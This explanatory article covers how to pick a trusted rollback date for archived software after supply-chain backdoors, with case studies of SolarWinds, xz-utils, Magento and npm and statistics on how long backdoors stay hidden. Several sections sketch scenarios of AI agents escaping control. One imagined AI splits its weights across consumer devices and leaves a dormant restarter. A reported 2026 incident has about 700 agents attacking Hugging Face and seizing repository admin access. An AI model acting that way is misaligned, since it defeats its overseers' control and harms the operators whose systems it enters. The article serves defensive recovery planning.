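# How to choose a trusted cutoff date for archived software when backdoors may lie hidden

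## What a trusted cutoff date is and why one is needed

When an intruder has taken over a group of computers, the people who run them usually erase the machines and reinstall the software from saved copies. That only helps if the copies are clean. An archive may hold snapshots from hundreds of different days, each an unchanged copy of a body of software as it stood at one moment. Somebody therefore has to choose a trusted cutoff date, which is the latest date from which the people rebuilding will accept archived software as clean for a given use.

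Backdoors make the cutoff date hard to choose. A backdoor is hidden access that someone put into software on purpose, such as a secret password that always works or a few lines of code that run any command sent over the network. The program otherwise works normally, so users see nothing wrong, and every backup includes the backdoor. Until someone discovers it, it is called a latent backdoor.

A very early cutoff date lowers the risk of including a hidden backdoor, but the older software also contains accidental flaws that programmers have since found and fixed. Anyone who has read the published descriptions of those flaws can use them to break in. The date is therefore a compromise that depends on how the software will be used. A machine that will never connect to a network can run much older software than a public web server can.

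### From source code to the user

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read, and keep it in a repository that records each change and who made it. Computers cannot run most source code directly, so a build machine compiles it, or translates it into instructions for the processor. People can read the compiled version only with great effort. The project packs the compiled program into a release, signs it and uploads it to a server. Other servers, called mirrors, often copy the release, and users' computers download and install it, often automatically.

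Nearly every program includes code from other projects. A dependency is other software that a program needs in order to compile or run. It has its own programmers, repository and build machine, and usually dependencies of its own.

Malicious code can enter anywhere along this route. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, pairs each stage with a real case. In one, a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used their access to the repository to add a change that redirected funds to themselves. In another, attackers broke into the server hosting the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes. In both cases the malicious code was in the repository, where a careful reader could have found it.

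Reading the source code does not help against attacks made further along the route from source to user. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds put an implant on the build machine that added malicious behaviour during each build. With The Great Suspender, a browser extension, the attacker published a release that did not come from its supposed source code. At Codecov, which makes software testing tools, the attacker bypassed the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to users' download location. One researcher ran mirrors for several popular package collections and could have served malicious packages from them. In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled a harmless-looking dependency and published a malicious compiled version with no matching change in its source.

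A release can differ widely from its source even when everyone involved is honest. Dietrich and White (2026) point out in *No Snake Oil* that Python's packaging step can run arbitrary code. The package a user installs can therefore differ from the repository, and an attacker can hide malicious changes among the innocent ones.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short number that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a one-line note or an entire operating system. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if someone recorded a file's hash in 2022 and a file you have today gives the same hash, it is the same file.

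A signature also ties a file to a person or an organisation. The project keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes a related number, its public key. To sign a release, the project combines the release's hash with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

Neither a valid signature nor a matching hash shows that a file is harmless. If an intruder controls the build machine, they can insert a backdoor before the project signs the release, and the signature will still be valid. Checking the hash can reveal a later swap, such as the one at Codecov, if users got the correct hash from somewhere the attacker could not change it.

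An operator can learn only so much by inspecting a backup. Google Cloud advises companies to treat backups as potentially hostile until proven otherwise. Its procedure transfers them one way into a separate recovery environment, checks their hashes against expected values, scans them for malware and compares them with backups already known to be good. This is sound advice, but malware scanners look for code that resembles known attacks or behaves suspiciously, and a well-made latent backdoor may do neither. The hash check and the comparison both rely on an earlier copy that somebody has decided to trust, so the procedure needs a cutoff date as an input.

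### Four dates that people confuse

"Software from 2022" can mean several things. For any archived program there are four dates to keep apart:

- the date when programmers finished writing the source code;
- the date when a build machine compiled it;
- the capture date, when the archive made its copy;
- the date when an attacker first gained access to any of the places the software passed through.

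The attacker may wait before using that access. The implant date is the day malicious code enters the source, the build or the release, and it falls on or after the day of first access.

As an example of how these dates interact, suppose a small project makes a file-transfer program and an archive takes a snapshot of it from time to time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2022 | The archive captures snapshot A, which contains version 4.0 |
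| 11 April 2022 | The programmers finish the source code of version 4.1 and start testing it |
| 2 May 2022 | An attacker logs in to the build machine with a stolen password |
| 1 June 2022 | The archive captures snapshot B, still with version 4.0 |
| 20 June 2022 | The attacker alters the build machine so that it adds a backdoor to whatever it compiles |
| 5 September 2022 | The build machine compiles version 4.1, and the project signs and releases it |
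| 1 December 2022 | The archive captures snapshot C, with version 4.1 |
| 1 February 2024 | The archive captures snapshot D, also with version 4.1 |
| 14 February 2024 | A user notices strange network traffic, traces it to the program and publishes the finding |

The backdoor's hidden period, from the implant date to public discovery, lasted almost 20 months. On 14 February 2024, an operator's natural instinct is to restore snapshot D, the last copy from before anyone saw the trouble, but it contains the backdoor. So does snapshot C, which a more cautious operator who goes back over a year might choose.

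Someone who went by the age of the code would also wrongly trust snapshot C. The programmers finished version 4.1 three weeks before the attacker arrived, and its source contains no malicious code. But the build machine compiled it in September, after the attacker had altered the machine.

Snapshot B is harder to trust. It is clean, because the attacker had not yet altered anything when the archive captured it, but the attacker had already been on the build machine for 30 days. To trust it, the operator has to know everything the attacker did in that time, including whether the attacker replaced the stored copy of version 4.0. For snapshot A, the operator only has to know that the attacker had not arrived yet, which is much easier to establish, so 1 May 2022 is the sensible cutoff.

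The cutoff applies to the capture date, measured against the attacker's first access, because capture is the last of three events. Let *w* be the date the code was written, *c* the date it was compiled, *s* the date the archive captured the compiled program, and *a* the date the attacker first gained access. Code has to be written before it can be compiled, and compiled before the resulting program can be archived, so *w* ≤ *c* ≤ *s*. If *s* < *a*, all three dates fall before the attacker's first access. An early *w* or *c* doesn't guarantee this. Code written before *a* may have been compiled after it, as snapshot C shows, and even if the program was compiled before *a*, someone may have swapped the file before the archive copied it.

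The rule works only if the attacker could not reach the archive itself, since otherwise the snapshot may have changed after its capture date. A snapshot that holds only source code has no compile date until somebody builds it, and the machine that builds it must also be clean. The rule also covers only the known attacker, so Snapshot A could still contain a backdoor that somebody else planted in 2019.

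In practice, *a* is the least reliable number. Investigators can find the earliest trace that an intruder left, but the intruder may have visited before then. A log that goes back 90 days cannot show a break-in from two years ago, and intruders delete logs. When *a* is uncertain, the operator has to add a margin based on how long backdoors tend to stay hidden.

### Who has to choose

Operators whose machines an intruder has entered, such as companies, hospitals and agencies, face this choice most often. Their one advantage is that programs and data do not need the same cutoff. A hospital can use last week's patient records with software from two years ago, as long as the older software can read them. The records need separate checks, because files can also carry an attack.

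Linux distributions face a larger version of the problem. A distribution is an operating system that its maintainers assemble from thousands of separate projects, and most distributions compile the code on their own build machines. *SLSA*, a document from the distribution publisher SUSE, identifies points of attack in the source, the build and the dependencies. When a component turns out to have a backdoor, as the compression tool xz-utils did in 2024, the maintainers have to decide which earlier version to go back to. They also have to find out whether the bad component was installed on their build machines, because everything those machines compiled while it was installed would be in doubt.

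The third group plans for an AI system escaping human control and spreading through the world's computers, which has not happened on a large scale. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on this emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which a total of 50 participants, including current and former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

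In all four sessions, the participants concluded that critical infrastructure might be too badly compromised to recover easily and that they would need to reset it to backups. The report names finance, food and health care. It does not discuss how old the backups would have to be or how anyone would check them. The scenario also gives no date for the agents' first access, and nobody could choose a backup without one. What people ask for in a two-hour game is weak evidence of what would work in a real emergency, but it does show that experienced officials turn to backups and assume that good ones will exist.

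A second RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers detecting such an incident, raising the alarm and containing the system. Its published summary does not mention restoring software, but it warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. The time before detection is another example of a hidden period.

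The strongest argument for keeping archives comes from outside RAND. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a hostile AI system from neutralising it. Shutting down networks and data centres may stop the system from acting, but dormant copies can survive, and switching everything back on too early would bring back the original threat. He imagines an AI system that splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. He thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but doubts that anyone would pay for it short of an almost existential disaster. The new equipment would also need software, and replacing the hardware would achieve little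 if that software came from a copy the AI system had already altered.

AI agents have already gained access to systems that distribute software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform from which people download AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers. Agents from the same group also gained administrator access to the internal repository that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages.

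The intruding agents do not seem to have planted anything in what Hugging Face distributes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, verified that its published packages were clean, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It does not explain how the company verified the packages. Still, this was an easy case for choosing a cutoff. The agents moved through the company's systems over a weekend and the company noticed within days, so a copy from the start of July would have predated the attack. The agents had got in through a malicious dataset, which is a good reason not to accept recent data unchecked.

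An AI system that escapes after a long period of ordinary work would be a much harder case. If it wrote or reviewed a project's code while everyone still trusted it, it had access from the day it started work. People would notice the escape, which corresponds to 14 February 2024 in the invented timeline, but the damage was done long before then. Some planners would therefore go back to a pre-AI snapshot, captured before AI systems could write or alter software at scale, though the exact date is disputed.

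## How long backdoors have stayed hidden

An operator who cannot date an attacker's first access has to add a safety margin, and past cases can help determine its size. Known backdoors have stayed hidden for anywhere from a few weeks to about six years. Investigators reconstructed the SolarWinds attack in unusual detail, and the sensible cutoff date changed considerably during their investigation.

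### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company that makes Orion, software large organisations use to manage their internal networks. Its customers included many big companies and much of the US federal government. The government later blamed the attack on Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The earliest trace of the attackers dates from January 2019. They had stolen login details and were studying the company's email and its software development systems. Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered the US Senate's questions on the company's behalf, wrote that investigators did not know how the attackers got in. The investigators also could not rule out an earlier entry, because the company had no data from further back.

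The attackers ran their first known test of inserting code into Orion on 12 September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In October, SolarWinds sent its customers an update that contained the test code, Krebs on Security (2021) reported. The tests went on through November, and nobody at the company noticed them.

The backdoor, known as SUNBURST, followed on 20 February 2020. The attackers inserted it using a program they had installed on the build machine, without changing the source code repository. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explains the method. Every second, the program checked whether the machine was compiling Orion. If it was, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after compilation. It made the swap only if the original file had the expected hash, because replacing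 a different version of the file might have broken the build and led programmers to investigate.

Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released three versions of Orion that contained the SUNBURST backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. SolarWinds estimated in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the attackers had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 of these customers. The attackers removed SUNBURST from the company's systems in June, six months before the company learned of it.

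Before SolarWinds learned of the backdoor, a customer reported suspicious activity. SolarWinds investigated with the customer and two security companies but did not find the cause. A second report, in November 2020, did not reveal it either. Formal testing would probably not have helped. SolarWinds told the Senate that the security certification it sought for Orion did not involve deep enough tests to catch SUNBURST. The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor after noticing that intruders had entered its own network. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, so the backdoor stayed hidden for just under ten months.

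Ten months would have been far too small a margin for anyone restoring Orion. A copy from January 2020 had no backdoor, but it could contain the attackers' test code. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, which made a copy from summer 2019 look safe. By May 2021 the company had found the traces from January 2019, so the attackers had been inside its systems all that summer. That moved the defensible cutoff back eight months, to the end of 2018. Even that cutoff is safe only if nothing happened in the period without data.

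The source code was safer than the compiled program. The attackers never changed the repository, so a copy of the source from May 2020 would have been free of SUNBURST, and a clean machine could have compiled a clean Orion from it. But nobody restoring the software in December 2020 could have known that the source was clean.

### Other documented cases

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gives the dates in the table for CCleaner and two small packages, jeilyfish and rpc-websocket. The ScreenOS case comes from *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (Lohn, 2018).

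| Software | Implant date | Discovery | Hidden period | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, a Windows maintenance tool | 2017 | September 2017 | More than a month | The security company Morphisec found it |
| SolarWinds Orion | 20 February 2020 | 12 December 2020 | Almost 10 months | FireEye noticed a break-in to its own network |
| jeilyfish, a Python package | 11 December 2018 | 12 December 2019 | 1 year | Someone reported it after the attacker published a second package that used it |
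| function-flag, a JavaScript package | July 2024 | September 2026 | About 2 years 2 months | Security researchers reported it |
| rpc-websocket, a JavaScript package | No date given | No date given | 3 years 4 months | A public advisory named it |
| Extensions for Magento, online shop software | 2019 to 2022 | April 2025 | About 3 to 6 years | Attackers started using it to take over shops |
| Juniper ScreenOS, a firewall operating system | No date given | Late 2015 | "Years" | Juniper disclosed it |

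The xz-utils backdoor of 2024, which lasted only a few weeks, would come near the top.

Of the cases with known dates, the Magento backdoor stayed hidden the longest. Three companies, Tigren, Meetanshi and Magesolution, sold extensions for Magento online shops. According to Sansec's *Backdoor found in popular ecommerce components* (2025), attackers broke into the companies' download servers and added a fake licence check to 21 extensions. Anyone who could send a file to the fake check could make the shop's server run the code in it. Sansec, which sells security software to online shops, found the backdoor after attackers began using it in April 2025, and estimated that between 500 and 1,000 shops were running it.

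This backdoor stayed hidden for at most six years. Sansec dates the packages by their year of publication, but someone who controls a download server can replace a 2019 package in 2021. There is some evidence for the early date, because the 2019 versions of the backdoor accept files from anybody and the later ones require a secret key, so the attackers seem to have improved it over the years.

The companies' statements were unreliable. Tigren denied being hacked and was still offering the backdoored packages on 30 April. It later told The Stack (*Dormant software backdoor wakes up puts hundreds of ecommerce stores at risk*) that its earlier server checks had missed the malware and that Sansec had helped it find the backdoor in an old version. An operator who asks a supplier whether last year's copy is clean may also get a sincere but wrong answer.

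The function-flag package belongs to a campaign called MALFEX on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Ahmed (2026) had covered the campaign by 30 September in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*. A week later, The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reported that a single attacker seems to have published 12 packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. Some of the eight installed a program that gives the attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and others led to one that steals data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. Three of the eight were still available on 7 October.

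When a user installs the latest version of function-flag, a script uses the package to draw text in a font called "Bloody". That font name triggers a hidden routine that downloads a program and runs it in an invisible window. The package had 37,419 downloads. A companion package, function-color, contains no malicious code of its own but lists function-flag as a dependency, so anyone who checked only function-color would have found nothing wrong.

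### Studies of many packages

A systematic survey should better show what is typical than individual cases, which get attention because they are dramatic. Ohm and colleagues searched a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs for malicious packages in the JavaScript, Python and Ruby package repositories. They began in the summer of 2019 and updated their results in January 2020. They identified 469 packages but could get the code of only 174, because the repositories delete malicious packages once someone reports them. For each, they counted the days between its upload and the advisory that exposed it.

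The packages lasted a mean of 209 days, with a median of 67 and a maximum of 1,216. The longest-lasting was rpc-websocket, an abandoned package that an attacker had taken over. A minority of packages lasted long enough to raise the mean to about three times the median. If every package had the same constant chance of discovery each day, a mean of 209 days would go with a median of about 145.

These figures are old, since the newest package dates from November 2019. They also describe a rather different kind of attack from the one that worries someone restoring an operating system. About 61% of the packages imitated the name of a popular package and relied on users mistyping it, and only 5% opened a backdoor to receive further instructions. All but 17 of the 174 packages fell into 21 groups with shared code or dependencies, so the number of separate attacks is closer to 38.

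The average may be too high because of the missing packages. Ohm and colleagues recovered many of their samples from mirrors and internet archives, which had more time to copy a package that stayed online for a year than one that disappeared in a day. If so, the typical malicious package of that period stayed online for less than 67 days.

In *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered a newer and much larger collection of 23,425 malicious packages released between 2018 and 2024. They found that attackers rarely hide malicious code in a dependency, the method the MALFEX attacker used with function-color, but that these attacks stay active the longest. This is bad for archives because a snapshot of a large system brings in thousands of dependencies that the operator did not choose individually.

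### How often programmers look at old code

Lohn, a researcher at RAND, studied how often programmers would have had an occasion to notice a backdoor, rather than collecting actual backdoors. He compared 87 versions of three open-source code bases and measured how much of each version had changed by the time of each later one. He assumed that programmers would discover a well-disguised backdoor only when they edited the line that contained it, but that any edit to the same file would be enough to reveal a crude one, such as a fixed password written into the code. He expected most real cases to fall between these extremes.

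He described the share *P* of the code that programmers have changed after *n* further versions with the formula

*P* = *A* × (1 − exp(−*λn*)).

Here *A* is the share that will ever change, *λ* sets how fast the changes come, and exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. For the main program code of the Firefox browser, Lohn estimated *A* at 0.777 and *λ* at 0.0369 for single lines. With these values, programmers would have edited 24% of the lines after ten versions and 60% after 40. Files change much faster than lines, and programmers would have touched 83% of them after ten versions.

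Firefox is an active project, but glibc, a library of basic functions that a huge number of programs use, changed slowly. Programmers changed only about 1% of its lines per version, and nearly 20% in total over some 20 versions. A disguised backdoor there would probably have survived the whole period.

In this model, it is also true that the longer a backdoor has survived, the less likely later edits are to remove it. About 22% of the Firefox lines never change. If an attacker hides a backdoor in a random line and it lasts 40 versions, the chance that it sits in one of those permanent lines rises from 22% to 56%. The backdoors most likely to remain in old software are in code that nobody has any reason to edit.

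Lohn estimated opportunities for discovery and had no actual discovery times to compare them with. Programmers can edit a line without understanding it, or find a backdoor by reading carefully without editing anything. The estimates leave out discovery through testing or through an attack in progress, which is how the SolarWinds and Magento cases were discovered. They also leave out backdoors added during the build. Lohn calls one of his code bases the GNU/Linux operating system, but his reference is to GNU tar, a program for packing files, and the code base's few hundred files fit tar much better than an operating system.

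The ScreenOS case suggests that Lohn's assumption about crude backdoors is too hopeful. Juniper disclosed two backdoors in ScreenOS in 2015. One was a subtle change to the encryption that helped an eavesdropper decrypt traffic. The other was a fixed password, which Lohn thinks even a casual reader of the code would have spotted, yet it remained there for years. ScreenOS was not open source, so fewer people read its code than read Firefox's, but the same is true of much of the software that companies have to restore.

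### Why the true figures are longer

All the observed hidden periods come from backdoors that somebody found. This would distort the averages even if nobody made a mistake collecting the data. A simple example shows how large the distortion can be.

Suppose attackers plant 1,000 backdoors on the same day, and each has the same small chance of discovery on every day that it stays hidden. The hidden periods then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Let the true mean be five years, and suppose that a researcher collects all the known cases after three years. The share discovered by then is 1 − exp(−3/5), or 45%, which gives the researcher 451 cases. None of them can have lasted more than three years. For a true mean *μ* and a waiting time *T*, the average among the discovered cases is

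*μ* − *T* × exp(−*T*/*μ*) / (1 − exp(−*T*/*μ*)).

With *μ* = 5 and *T* = 3, this comes to 5 − 3 × 0.549/0.451, or about 1.35 years, so the researcher would report roughly a quarter of the true mean. The other 549 backdoors will last eight years on average, the three already past plus five more, because in this model the chance of finding a backdoor does not change with its age.

Changing the true mean makes surprisingly little difference to what the researcher sees:

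| True mean hidden period | Share discovered after 3 years | Average among those discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 0.84 years |
| 2 years | 78% | 1.14 years |
| 5 years | 45% | 1.35 years |
| 10 years | 26% | 1.43 years |
| 20 years | 14% | 1.46 years |

The observed average cannot exceed 1.5 years, half the three-year waiting time. A researcher who measures 1.4 years could hardly tell whether the true mean is five years or twenty. The number of backdoors still hidden would show which is right, but nobody can count them.

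Real collections mix backdoors of different ages, but they include recent ones only if someone found them quickly. Ohm and colleagues finished their collection in January 2020, so it could include a package uploaded in July 2019 only if someone exposed it within about six months. They also found that the number of malicious uploads was rising, which gives recent packages, whose hidden periods are necessarily short, more weight in the average.

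The collections may miss many backdoors. Zhou and colleagues found little overlap between the lists that different companies and researchers had compiled. This suggests that there are probably many more malicious packages that none of them has found, although the searchers may simply have looked in different places. Zhou and colleagues also counted a package as malicious only if the official collection had removed it, so their own collection depends on successful detection. That rule would have excluded the three MALFEX packages still online on 7 October.

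Even less is recorded about backdoors in ordinary programs than about those in throwaway packages. To test a detection tool, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) assembled what they describe in *ROSA* as the largest set of backdoors yet used for this purpose. It contained seven real backdoors and ten that they had made themselves. Many published reports refer to samples that no longer exist or to devices that are hard to obtain. Kokkonis and colleagues also note that checking software for backdoors takes so much expert time that people often don't do it.

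The way backdoors are discovered makes this selection bias worse. SUNBURST and the Magento backdoor were discovered because attackers used them. A backdoor kept in reserve for a single occasion gives defenders nothing to notice, and that kind is the most dangerous to someone restoring old software. Sansec remarks that backdoors rarely go undetected for six years, but it can only know this about backdoors that have been detected.

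### How large a margin the record supports

One way to judge a margin is to try it on known cases. Going back 209 days, the mean from Ohm and colleagues, from 12 December 2020 leads to 17 May 2020, when SolarWinds was distributing the backdoored versions of Orion. Going back a year avoids SUNBURST but lands just after the attackers' tests. Going back two years reaches a few weeks before the first known trace of the attackers.

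In April 2025, a shop owner with a backdoored Magento extension would have needed a margin of about seven years to be sure of predating all the backdoored packages. A two-year margin would not have helped, and neither would a five-year margin if Sansec is right about the 2019 packages.

Hidden periods are also too short to use directly, because they leave out the time between the attacker's first access and the implant date. The SolarWinds attackers had access for at least 13 months before they planted the backdoor, which is longer than the backdoor then stayed hidden. There is no such gap when an attacker uploads a new package of their own, so an operator can't use the package studies to estimate how long the gap usually is.

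Known cases give a lower bound on how long a backdoor can stay hidden, which is more than three years in a small package and probably about six in commercial software. A lack of complaints about a three-year-old copy is therefore no reason to assume it is clean. The cases also suggest that many backdoors are found quickly and a few very slowly, so the average time to discovery is a poor basis for a safety margin.

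We cannot derive a safe age for archived software from the known cases. When Ohm and colleagues finished their collection in January 2020, the longest hidden period in it was 1,216 days. If Sansec's dates are correct, some of the Magento backdoors were already in place by then and stayed hidden far longer. A seven-year margin would cover every case in the table that has a known date, but we cannot tell from these cases how many undiscovered backdoors are older than that.

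## Choosing a rollback point after the xz-utils backdoor

The xz-utils backdoor stayed hidden for only five weeks in early 2024, but the attacker had contributed to the project for more than two years before planting it. When the news broke, Linux distributions had hours or days to decide how much of that earlier work they could still trust, and they chose different versions.

The core of xz-utils is liblzma, a library that many other programs load to read or write compressed data. Lasse Collin, who helped design the file format between 2005 and 2008, was still maintaining the project in 2021 as an unpaid hobby.

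### How the attacker got in

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a patch, or proposed change. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes this patch and those that followed over the next months as harmless. In spring 2022, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. *Closing the Chain* (2025) lists both as suspected sock puppets, or fake identities controlled by the attackers. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited his work and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

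By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to the repository without waiting for Collin. During 2023, Jia Tan began to build and sign the project's releases. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a service that Jia Tan controlled.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of the backdoor to the repository in disguised form, and the next day published version 5.6.0, which contained the complete backdoor. Debian, one of the largest distributions, accepted 5.6.0 into its development version on 26 February. The backdoor set off warnings in a tool that checks how programs use memory, so Jia Tan altered it and published 5.6.1 on 9 March. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1.

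Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins to a test machine had become slow. According to his report, which Delalande (2024) quoted on a security mailing list, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund told Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) attributes the discovery partly to luck.

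The xz-utils attacker planted the backdoor almost 28 months after submitting their first patch. That is more than twice the 13 months for which the SolarWinds attackers are known to have had access before planting SUNBURST.

### Where the backdoor was

Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts, and neither worked without the other. The larger part was code disguised as two compressed files in a folder of test data. A compression project needs such files, including some that are deliberately damaged. The project had documented for years that many of these files were made by hand, so there was no source code to compare them with.

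The other part was a script that unpacked the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma during compilation. Jia Tan put this script only in the release package, never in the repository. The xz-utils release package is a compressed file of source code that distributions download and compile. Such packages normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so one more did not look suspicious, although a tool that compares the two would have listed it.

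The script acted only when someone built a package in the Debian or Red Hat format for ordinary PC processors. The altered liblzma then interfered with the SSH server, the program that handles remote logins, and let the attacker run commands without logging in. The SSH server does not normally load liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified theirs so that it did.

Because the script existed only in the release package, Arch Linux and Alpine Linux were able to keep version 5.6.1 and compile it from the repository instead. This removed the known backdoor but left the disguised files and everything else Jia Tan had written. Other distributions wanted to go back to an earlier version.

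### The candidate versions

The rule of accepting only copies captured before the attacker's first access is hard to apply here because Jia Tan gained access in stages. He or she could at first only submit changes, then commit them, and finally build the releases. The main candidate rollback points fall at different stages.

| Version | Published | Who built the release package | Jia Tan's access at the time |
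|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.5 | By November 2023 | Jia Tan | Committing directly and building releases |
| 5.4.2 | 18 March 2023 | Collin | Committing directly for at least 11 weeks |
| 5.4.1 | 11 January 2023 | Collin | Committing directly for at least 12 days |
| 5.2.5 | By December 2020 | Collin | None |

Debian went back to 5.4.5 on 28 March, the day Freund contacted it. Its users had been running that version until late February, so the change was unlikely to break anything. The public advisory, *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024), treated every version from 5.5.1alpha (uploaded on 1 February) onward as compromised. That was slightly too broad, since the backdoor first appeared in 5.6.0, but being cautious about a test version did no harm.

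In *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, an entry in Debian's list of clean-up tasks after the attack, a team member called 5.4.5 an emergency stopgap. Jia Tan had built and signed that version, and nobody yet knew exactly what the backdoor did or whether Jia Tan had planted anything earlier. The team considered following Gentoo to 5.4.2, or using 5.4.1, which was already in Debian's stable release. The entry was still open more than a year later.

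Gentoo, a distribution whose users compile most of their own software, restored 5.4.2 on the evening of 29 March. James (2024), who made the change, knew of no specific problem with later releases but explained in Gentoo's bug report that 5.4.2 was the last one Collin had signed. Gentoo had removed 5.4.2 from its collection some time before but still had the old hash on record. The restored release matched that hash, so Jia Tan could not have swapped the file in the meantime.

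According to the review Collin published on the Tukaani project's website, he built and signed the release package for 5.4.2, and Jia Tan signed the tag, a label in the repository that marks which state of the code counts as that version. *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, however, lists 5.4.2 as Jia Tan's first release, and *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) repeats this. Before Collin's review, a Gentoo user had also noticed Jia Tan's signature on the tag. James replied that Gentoo checks the package, which has a separate signature, against Collin's key.

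So Gentoo was right about 5.4.2, and the timeline is wrong to call 5.4.1 Collin's last release before the attack. Version 5.4.1 was the last one before the attack for which he made both the tag and the package. A package that Collin built is unlikely to contain an extra script like the one in 5.6.0, but it could still contain malicious changes that Jia Tan had made in the repository.

One person was worried enough by those changes to ask Debian to return to a version from before Jia Tan's arrival. In the request, which a user copied into Gentoo's bug report, the requester counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan. That total included all 700 commits since 7 January 2023, even those under other people's names, because someone with direct access could have forged the names. The requester also pointed out that Jia Tan had studied the security of xz-utils closely and could have added a subtle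 memory error that let a specially made compressed file take over a program. Such an error would look like an honest mistake and could be more dangerous than the known backdoor.

On that count, 5.4.1 would have avoided nearly all the suspect commits, since it came out only four days after 7 January. The author nevertheless suggested 5.3.1, from before Jia Tan's first contribution. James objected that 5.3.1 was a development version not meant for general use, so anyone going back that far would need a 5.2 version. He also had not finished checking whether other programs relied on functions added in 5.4, which would break if xz-utils went back to 5.2.

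The same disagreement came up at Linux From Scratch, a project that publishes instructions for compiling a Linux system by hand. In *xz-5.6.2*, Xi identified 5.2.5 as the most recent release without any of Jia Tan's commits. But that release's program for searching compressed files was known to mishandle maliciously chosen file names. Anyone using 5.2.5 would have to backport the later fix, applying it by itself to the older version. This was less of an obstacle for Debian, which had added the fix to its own copy of 5.2.5 in April 2022.

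Bruce Dubbs, who also works on Linux From Scratch, thought this reaction was "pretty extreme". Xi had mentioned a list of at least nine suspicious commits, and Dubbs found that at least one only corrected spelling and spacing. He also wondered whether someone had stolen an honest programmer's credentials, and suggested waiting 24 hours. Freund had considered a break-in too, but thought it less likely because the same person had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor caused.

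Waiting was sensible for Linux From Scratch. Its users do not build Debian or Red Hat packages, so the malicious script did not run there and a delay would do little harm. Debian needed an answer the same day because it had users whose computers were open to the attacker.

For distributions that could not wait, I think Gentoo's choice was the easiest to defend on what people knew on 29 March. -> placeholder

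### Programs compiled while the bad version was installed

Replacing xz-utils did not make programs already compiled on build machines trustworthy. On 29 March, Allbery (2024) wrote on Debian's mailing list that the biggest open question was what the backdoor did. Many programs, including the one that installs Debian's software, load the xz-utils library liblzma, and many Debian developers were running affected versions. If the backdoor had also stolen secret keys or altered other programs, Debian would have far more to clean up. He thought finding out would require reverse-engineering the code.

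Ubuntu was about to publish the beta of its 24.04 release, Noble Numbat, when the backdoor was discovered. According to Watson (2024), the backdoored xz-utils had been in the release's staging area for some time and had briefly reached the main collection. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced in *Noble Numbat Beta delayed* (2024) that it would delete every package it had compiled for 24.04 after 26 February and rebuild them all on newly installed machines. The beta came out on 11 April, a week late.

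*What's happening in Noble repositories?* quotes an Ubuntu developer on the rollback. The provisional list had 7,207 packages for ordinary PC processors alone. The team first copied back into the collection, one at a time, older versions compiled before the bad xz-utils arrived. They then deleted the newer compiled versions, which was the slowest step, before they began recompiling the same source code.

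This second cutoff applied to the date of compilation, so a program finished in March 2024 could stay as long as it was recompiled on a clean machine.

Jia Tan added the malicious code to xz-utils on 23 February and published it in version 5.6.0 on the 24th, but Canonical described 26 February as the day the code entered xz-utils. Debian accepted 5.6.0 on 26 February, according to Debian's changelog for xz-utils (2025). Ubuntu takes most of its packages from Debian, so that date still worked as a cutoff for Ubuntu. It would have been two days too late for someone who downloaded 5.6.0 directly from the project.

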